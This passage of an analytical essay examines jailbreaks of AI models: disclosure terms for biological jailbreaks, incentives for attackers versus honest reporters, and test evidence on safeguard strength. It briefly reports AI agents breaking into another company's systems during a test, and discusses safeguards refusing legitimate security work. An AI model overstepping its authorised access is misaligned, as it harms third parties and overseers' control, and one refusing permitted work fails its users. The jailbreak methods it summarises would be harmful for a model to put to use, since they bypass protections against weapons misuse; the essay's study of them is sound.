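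The two propose a narrower agreement that would permanently cover only the full prompts and the harmful answers. The finder could describe her work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period without one. She could tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time. The NDA would work more like an embargo in software security, which usually lasts a few months and doesn't stop a finder from warning others privately.

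| | Current biology bounties | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and harmful answers | Secret | Secret |
| General account of the finding | Secret unless the developer consents | Allowed after a fix or an agreed period |
| Warning other developers | Legally unclear | Allowed |
| Telling a government | Needs consent | Allowed |

The end date is important because without one a developer has little reason to hurry. But the deadlines that worked for software may not work for a biological jailbreak. When Project Zero publishes a flaw after 90 days, customers can install a patch or switch the product off. The public has no such protection against a jailbreak, so if the developer has ignored the report, publishing the details mainly helps people who want to misuse them.

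A fix doesn't necessarily make publication safe either. The technique may still work on other companies' models, including some with published weights that nobody can repair, and a small change may get it past the new classifier. The answers the model already gave also remain dangerous after the developer closes the jailbreak, because people are still vulnerable to the weapons they describe. Terrorists would read a published technique too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

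Biologists have had a similar argument. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice the following spring after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in full. Supporters of publication argued that the details would help scientists watch for dangerous mutations in nature, and that there was no practical way to share them only with people who had a good reason to see them.

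Neither argument is as strong for a biological jailbreak. Only a few safeguards teams at known companies need the exact prompt, so it is much easier to restrict who receives it. Other researchers can learn from a description of the general weakness or an example that uses harmless questions. There is a reasonable case for keeping the working prompt and its answers secret indefinitely, even if the developer behaves badly. In that case, the researcher could take the details to a government or to CERT, and publish only that she had reported a serious flaw, to whom, and how many days she had waited.

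## Learning from an attack without rewarding the attacker

A developer can learn of a flaw from a researcher's private report or from a criminal's demand for money. The fix may be the same either way, but how the developer treats the sender affects what the next person does. Some people will do harm if it brings them money, fame, a job or a change in policy. But fewer people will report flaws if companies or prosecutors punish everyone who finds one.

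### Two ways to get the incentives wrong

Suppose somebody has found a flaw and can either exploit it or report it. Ignoring conscience, which stops most people, exploiting it pays better when

*G* − *q* × *S* > *L* − *r* × *S*

*G* is what the person who found the flaw would gain from exploiting it, *L* is what she would gain from reporting it, and *S* is what she would lose if punished. Her chance of being punished is *q* if she exploits the flaw and *r* if she reports it. In this invented example, *G* is $30,000, *L* is $15,000 and *q* is 10%.

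| Penalty (*S*) | Risk for honest finders (*r*) | Exploiting is worth | Reporting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $200,000 | 10% | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| $100,000 | None | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| $200,000 | None | $10,000 | $15,000 |

In the first two rows, she runs the same risk of punishment whether she reports the flaw or exploits it, so the penalty doesn't affect which choice is more profitable. Exploiting the flaw stays $15,000 more profitable however harsh the penalty, and doubling it only turns reporting into a loss. The harsher penalty deters exploitation once honest finders are safe from it, which is a practical reason for good-faith rules.

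The usual answer is for a developer to study every attack, whoever carried it out, and use what it learns. It pays, thanks or hires only people who followed rules it had published before they started. Publishing the rules first matters because an attacker can demand a reward if the company can decide on one afterwards.

### How Uber crossed the line

In November 2016 hackers emailed Joseph Sullivan, chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber. They had stolen records on about 57 million users and wanted a large payment to delete them. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days earlier, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

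The hackers had got in much as the 2014 intruder had, with a key that an engineer had left in code. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme. The programme's nominal cap was $10,000, according to court documents quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data.

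The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* calls these attackers "fundamentally different from legitimate bug bounty recipients", because they had exploited the flaw and taken personal data instead of just reporting it. Uber's information security chief told the Senate in 2018 that the payment did not fit the bug bounty programme, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Sullivan's staff had quickly confirmed the theft, so Uber was mainly paying for silence and a promise to delete the data. The payment did not stop the hackers, who went on to break into the training site Lynda.com and tried to ransom its data too.

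Uber's new chief executive fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November 2017. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which is knowingly concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Security Boulevard's *Former Uber CISO's Conviction Affirmed by Trial Court* (2023) explains that the trial court treated the payment to the hackers and the NDA as evidence of concealment, though neither conviction was for the payment itself.

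To prove misprision, prosecutors had to show that the hackers had committed a felony. Sullivan argued that the NDA had retroactively authorised their access. McKeown (2025), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, rejected this argument. The law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and she read the present tense to mean that permission counts only at the moment of access, so the later NDA could not make the hackers' conduct legal.

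In a footnote, the court considers what would happen to bug bounties if companies could change permission retroactively. A hacker could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on immunity as part of the deal. A company could also withdraw permission from a researcher who had followed the rules, and fear of this might deter honest researchers. The court did not decide whether a bounty's rules can authorise access in advance, so participants' legal position is less certain than they might assume. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

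Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a breach, and his case divided the profession, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Security Boulevard points out that honest bounty programmes often demand secrecy too. But an AI developer that makes its bounty hunters sign an NDA before they start differs greatly from Uber, which wrote false terms for people who had already stolen the data and hid the theft from an agency that was asking about such thefts.

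### Payment

Research on kidnapping offers the longest record of what happens when victims pay. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they give in. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

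Other research gives less support to refusing ransom. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) cites a study from the 1970s that found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later political kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that the US policy of refusal makes Americans less of a target. Americans were about a fifth of the Western hostages taken since 2001 but almost half of those murdered, and the think tank believes the policy contributed to failures to get hostages back. Both sides could be right, since payments may encourage kidnapping in general even if one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens.

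Some governments are trying to combat ransomware, malicious software used to lock or steal data and demand payment, by refusing to pay. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying in November 2021. In the first half of 2022, attackers still hit ten of them, including school districts and colleges, and none paid, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*. Without a comparison with earlier years or similar states, these numbers can't show whether the ban prevented any attacks.

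North Carolina also forbids public bodies from communicating with the attackers, The Record reports. The law firm Connell Foley objects that such contact can reveal the scope of an attack and buy time for repairs. If so, the state avoids rewarding attackers but also loses some information about the attacks.

Britain plans to stop some ransomware victims from paying while still collecting information about attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced on 3 December that the government would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require medium and large businesses to report attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that businesses would have 72 hours to report an attack and would have to file a second report after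 28 days. The government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure the ban covers, and Martin got no answer when he asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Negotiators quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* expect some attackers to respond with more aggressive threats.

An AI developer can refuse to pay for a jailbreak more easily than a family can refuse to pay a ransom. Only the kidnapper can release the hostage, but a developer that hosts its model can search its own records for the jailbreak technique, and someone else may report it. Refusing is much harder if the attacker holds stolen customer data, because the customers bear the consequences.

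### Publicity

Refusing to pay doesn't take away every reward. The RAND article notes that terrorists gained publicity from kidnappings even when governments rejected their demands. Pranksters and some hobbyists want only an audience.

Most evidence on imitation comes from acts other than attacks on AI systems. *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (Holden, 1986) found that hijackings in the United States led to further attempts only if they succeeded. Press coverage can also affect imitation. In 1987 Viennese newspapers agreed to report suicides on the city's underground less sensationally, and suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% from the first half of the year to the second (Sonneck and colleagues, 1994, *Imitative Suicide on the Viennese Subway*). However, the Vienna figures cover one city and a small number of cases, and suicidal people may have little in common with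 people who attack chatbots.

This is enough to justify some easy precautions. A threat report can describe the method and the fix, state clearly which attempts failed, and leave out the attacker's nickname and boasts, which defenders don't need. A developer can't take away a well-known jailbreaker's existing following, but it can offer competing publicity by naming people who report privately and letting them describe their work after a fix.

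### Jobs for former attackers

Robert Morris, whose worm led to the creation of CERT, later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Alex Albert, who collected jailbreaks on a public website, went to work for Anthropic. People remember careers like these more easily than those of offenders nobody hired. There seems to be no good study of whether careers like Morris's and Albert's encourage others to attack.

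Britain's National Crime Agency (2017), in *Pathways into Cyber Crime*, found that many young offenders cared more about completing a challenge and impressing their peers than about money. A legal contest can offer both. Employers can then recruit from the results, so the job rewards skill shown within the rules.

Hiring someone years after an offence creates little incentive to commit one, since few people would accept a conviction for a distant and uncertain job. Offering a job to someone who still has a working attack is much riskier, because the job then serves as a ransom.

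### Leniency for those who come forward

The best evidence for leniency comes from price-fixing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has spared the first member of a cartel to confess from prosecution. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time the policy began and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones.

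Cartel members hurry to confess because another member might do so first. Groups that sell access to jailbroken models have the same weakness. Storm-2139's members began blaming one another soon after Microsoft's lawsuit became public, and a formal offer to the first one to cooperate might have produced more than accusations. A similar offer would probably achieve less with someone who works alone, because there is no accomplice who might confess first.

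Courts can also reward offenders who help investigators after their arrest. In 2018 the three creators of Mirai, a program that hijacked huge numbers of internet-connected devices, received probation instead of prison after helping the FBI with other investigations. The FBI gained expertise, but other offenders may conclude that skilled people can bargain their way out of prison.

American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI developer could offer similar protection to a tester who strays outside a bounty's scope, provided she stops, deletes any personal data and reports what happened at once. The developer could safely promise this in advance because a thief couldn't meet the conditions.

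### How governments can avoid rewarding the accuser

A regulation can also be a reward if it takes a competitor's product off the market, as the June order did with Claude Fable 5. But officials can't simply ignore interested parties, because rivals are among the few organisations able to find serious flaws.

American drug regulators have dealt with this problem for years. Anyone can petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a medicine's safety, and makers of brand-name drugs have used petitions to delay cheaper copies. In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying an approval over such a petition unless public health requires it. Petitioners also have to certify when they learned of the safety problem and who is paying them. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that the FDA rejected 92% of the petitions covered by this law between 2011 and 2015, though it still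 had to read them all to find the other 8%.

A government could similarly publish what a report about an AI model must show before officials will restrict the model. For example, the reported technique might have to work repeatedly, across several kinds of serious misuse, and give help that people can't already get from other models. Under this threshold, a prankster's screenshot would not trigger a ban, however many people shared it. Fixed thresholds may not fit a new kind of danger, so a government could keep an emergency power that lapses after a few days unless independent testers confirm the danger.

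Independent checking is especially important when most reports are minor. Suppose a government receives 100 reports a year, of which two describe a real emergency, and a quick check judges each report correctly 90% of the time. If officials acted on every positive result, they would on average restrict 9.8 models unnecessarily and 1.8 for good reason. Requiring a second, equally accurate check whose errors were independent of the first would reduce the unnecessary restrictions to about 1 and the justified ones to 1.6. Officials would avoid nearly nine mistaken orders a year and miss one more emergency about every five or six years. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed emergency would be, so briefly pausing a model during the second check may be justified in the gravest cases.

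Once testers have confirmed a technique, they should try it on every comparable model and apply the same threshold to each. A company that complains about a competitor then has to expect tests of its own products, which makes a purely tactical complaint less attractive. This could also discourage an honest complaint from a company that knows its own model is vulnerable. Officials could reduce this risk by giving the company that complained a short, fixed time to repair its model before they publish the results.

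### May anyone use knowledge gained by wrongdoing?

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred the use of Nazi data in a study of phosgene, a poison gas, after some of its own scientists protested. Nazi doctors had obtained the data by exposing prisoners to the gas. People who reject such data argue that using it makes the victims serve someone else's purpose a second time and lends the crime some respectability. Those who would use it reply that refusing does nothing for the dead and may lead to the deaths of people the data could protect.

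A flaw in an AI model is an easier case, because refusing to act on it would leave the next victims exposed. The objection is stronger when a developer wants to use the stolen or abusive material itself. The developer can learn how an extortionist worked without keeping the medical records he stole. Training a classifier on fake sexual images of real women might protect others, but it would also use those women again without their consent.

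It also matters whether whoever benefits helped bring about the wrong. American courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly to give them less reason to break the law. They don't usually exclude what a private thief found without police encouragement. By the same reasoning, a company may fix a flaw that a criminal exposed, but it has a much weaker claim to benefit if it hinted that it would pay for the break-in.

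One can be glad of an attack's results and still think the attacker deserves no credit. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the person. Immanuel Kant would also have denied the attacker credit, since he thought an act had moral worth only if the person did it from duty.

An attacker might deserve less blame if his attack leads to better security. People blame a careless driver more if he kills a child than if the road happens to be empty, although he was equally careless in both cases. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed such cases as "moral luck". If bad luck can increase blame, it seems inconsistent to say that good luck can never reduce it. But the driver is answerable for a danger he created, whereas a thief whose crime leads to better security only gave other people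 a problem to solve. Someone who meant to expose a flaw has a better claim to thanks, even if, like Hobbs with his locks, he also had something to sell.

### What to learn, withhold and offer

| Adversary | What to learn | What to withhold | What to offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and states | Patterns across accounts, and where the model helped most | Ransom, retroactive bounties, fame | Leniency for the first member of a group to come forward |
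| Pranksters | Which public features are easy to abuse | Attention to the person, rushed rules | Contests before launch |
| Jailbreak hobbyists | The technique and its likely variants | Payment for attacks posted before a fix | An open reporting channel, public credit, bounties with clear rules |
| Leakers | Hidden decisions and ignored warnings | Protection for releasing weights or working attacks | Safe routes to regulators, and freedom to discuss company rules and contracts |
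| Hostile critics and litigants | Failures that others can reproduce, and facts that emerge in court | Policy changes based on unchecked claims | Access for independent tests, and fair compensation for proven harm |
| Commercial rivals | The flaw, and which other models share it | Restrictions on a competitor before independent tests | Mutual testing, and the same thresholds for everyone |

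## Have safeguards become stronger, and did adversaries cause it?

Most of the fixes described so far blocked one technique or responded to one scandal. They don't show that AI models as a whole have become harder to misuse, or that hostile acts caused any improvement. Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so outsiders can rarely use their figures to compare companies.

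### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, tried the same attacks on four hosted models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the techniques for another 500.

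The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every jailbreak on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tried each one on a small sample first and ran only the successful ones on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

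| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Another program graded the answers. In a check against human graders, it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks but counted only 2% of failures as successes, so the true totals may be higher.

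Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts is also statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of those would be 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The ranking looks fairly solid. The security company F5 (2026) runs a separate ranking, in which Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, and the results show that a newer model isn't always better protected. The expert's jailbreaks included ten universal ones for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four subjects.

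### How long an expert needs

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards with human experts who change their approach when an attack fails, and it measures how long they take to succeed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts broke the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second model's.

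AISI did not name the models. If different companies made them, part of the fortyfold difference may be due to the company rather than the passage of time. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. Times also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

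By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to find one that defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI found none for either model.

| Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | AISI |
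|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each failure |
| Access | The same as a paying customer's | OpenAI's exact policy wording, its monitor's reasoning and live classifier verdicts |
| Tasks | Written answers in five subjects | Cyberattacks, including long tasks for agents |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they cost too much to run on this scale. Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Most real attackers are more persistent than FAR.AI's software but know much less about the safeguards than AISI's testers did.

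Persistence alone can make attacks much more likely to succeed. Cisco tested 15 hosted models with single messages and with attacks spread over a conversation. Against GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded 3% of the time and conversations succeeded 25% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2% and 11%.

Timing may also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported before the launch on 9 July, and FAR.AI tested the model the following week. AISI expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

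The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on the attackers' skill as well as the defences. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If attackers keep improving, a model that takes seven hours to break now is better protected than one that took seven hours a year earlier.

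### Results from autumn 2026

The newest figures concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that in a test of prompt injections against agents, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about one-eighteenth as many succeeded.

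Comparisons like these can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models are bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise its training examples, the company took half of the test attacks from a source it had not used in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adjusted their strategy during a conversation, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement.

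Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore become much harder to bypass, especially for someone relying on public techniques. The evidence of similar improvement at Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is much weaker.

### Are smarter models harder to fool?

Safeguards may have become stronger without any influence from adversaries, because a more intelligent model might see through more tricks. AISI examined this with attacks from a public contest it held with Gray Swan, comparing each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. The relationship was weak, with differences in score accounting for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097).

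AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. The R² is evidence against the rival explanation, but it doesn't prove this one because the calculation doesn't include spending. It also doesn't show why a company decided to spend.

Letting a model think for longer may still help. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation was 45 percentage points lower against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched on. But even this improvement depends partly on someone choosing that setting.

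### Why the same attacks helped some companies more than others

FAR.AI's test of four companies suggests that publishing attacks is not enough to make models safer. Most of the techniques came from public sources, yet only Anthropic and OpenAI could resist them, while Google and SpaceXAI could not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

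Rich Barton-Cooper had also privately warned SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. Nine months later, Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to break.

Public attacks prompt some fixes. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the prompts they collected because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The underlying methods often worked again with new wording.

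The two companies that did well are the only two of the four that pay for reports of universal jailbreaks. Bounties may have contributed to the difference, but a company that worries about misuse is likely to spend on both bounties and classifiers. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of bounties from the effect of that broader concern.

The contrast between Anthropic's open cybersecurity channel and its closed biology programme suggests that outside pressure can make a company more open, but it is much weaker evidence of how strong the safeguards are. Biology seems to have had the stronger defences, even though its channel was closed. AISI had already found in 2025 that biological misuse was among the most heavily defended subjects, although no public scandal on the scale of the June suspension had forced companies to act. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of test cases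 in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The two sets of cases differ, however, and biology may be easier to protect because fewer people have an honest need for the blocked answers.

### Company policy, authorised testers and law

The timing of the main improvements fits the companies' own policies better than it fits any particular attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies had policies that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

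OpenAI first rated a released model's cybersecurity abilities "High" in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. It later delayed parts of Astra's development and release because its tests suggested the model might reach the next level, "Critical". In both cases OpenAI was responding to what a model could do, before outsiders could misuse it.

An accident that no adversary caused also helped strengthen safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It then added controls to stop models from taking unauthorised actions.

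The clearest evidence that attacks led to stronger safeguards comes from authorised testing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak let it solve none. Because this comparison uses the same attack on the same model, it is better evidence than chronology alone, though it covers only one attack. Four outside organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch.

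Adversaries still deserve some credit for what authorised testers achieve. FAR.AI got many of its techniques from forums where people share jailbreaks without any developer's permission, and without criminals there would be little reason to hire testers. But the net-effect test concerns what a particular hostile act changed, and companies can prepare for crime in general before anyone else is harmed.

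The law explains little of the improvement so far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, months after Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences, and it sets no minimum strength for safeguards. All four companies are American and face broadly similar rules, so the law can't easily explain the gap between them.

The government's order against Fable 5 had a more direct effect, since it led to a new classifier. It may also have influenced OpenAI, which in September promised a round-the-clock response to jailbreaks and said it was working with partners on a common rating system, much as Anthropic had done in July. OpenAI might have done this anyway.

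FAR.AI's leaderboard could provide better evidence in future, because it will add new models as companies release them. Outsiders can then see whether Google and SpaceXAI improve their safeguards after a public embarrassment. If their next models resist only the techniques in FAR.AI's collection, the companies probably just prepared for the test.

### The cost to honest users

Stronger safeguards usually interrupt more legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The company acknowledged that this could inconvenience honest users. It let people using ChatGPT and its programming app retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

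OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run. They can stop an agent in the middle of a long task that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, but if the agent is running through another company's software, the task stops.

Much of this burden falls on people who defend computer systems, because their work resembles an attack. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing and red-teaming. Safety researchers have the same difficulty. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their test questions because hosted models often refused.

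Developers can make safeguards less restrictive for legitimate users by checking who they are. OpenAI gives verified security specialists more freedom through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, but people who want to remain anonymous can't benefit because users have to prove their identity.

Training can also shift the balance between refusing too much and too little. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious requests, up from 4.2%. These figures are for the model alone, and OpenAI's separate monitors may catch some of the unsafe answers. Astra later made fewer errors of both kinds in OpenAI's broader safety tests, so a developer doesn't always have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

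The value of the remaining interruptions depends partly on other companies' models. The interruptions do little for public safety if a criminal can get the same help from Grok after spending $58.

### Models that nobody can recall

A criminal may not need a hosted model, since anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which the developer can't recall. Davies found that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their test.

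These models are also catching up. In 2026 AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking abilities of leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards on the best hosted models may therefore give defenders only about half a year to prepare, a delay that AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A hostile act that strengthens a hosted model's safeguards can protect people only until a model without working safeguards catches up.

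Developers who publish weights have to build in protection before release. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for models that biologists use to study proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. However, someone who downloads such a model may be able to restore the missing knowledge with further training.
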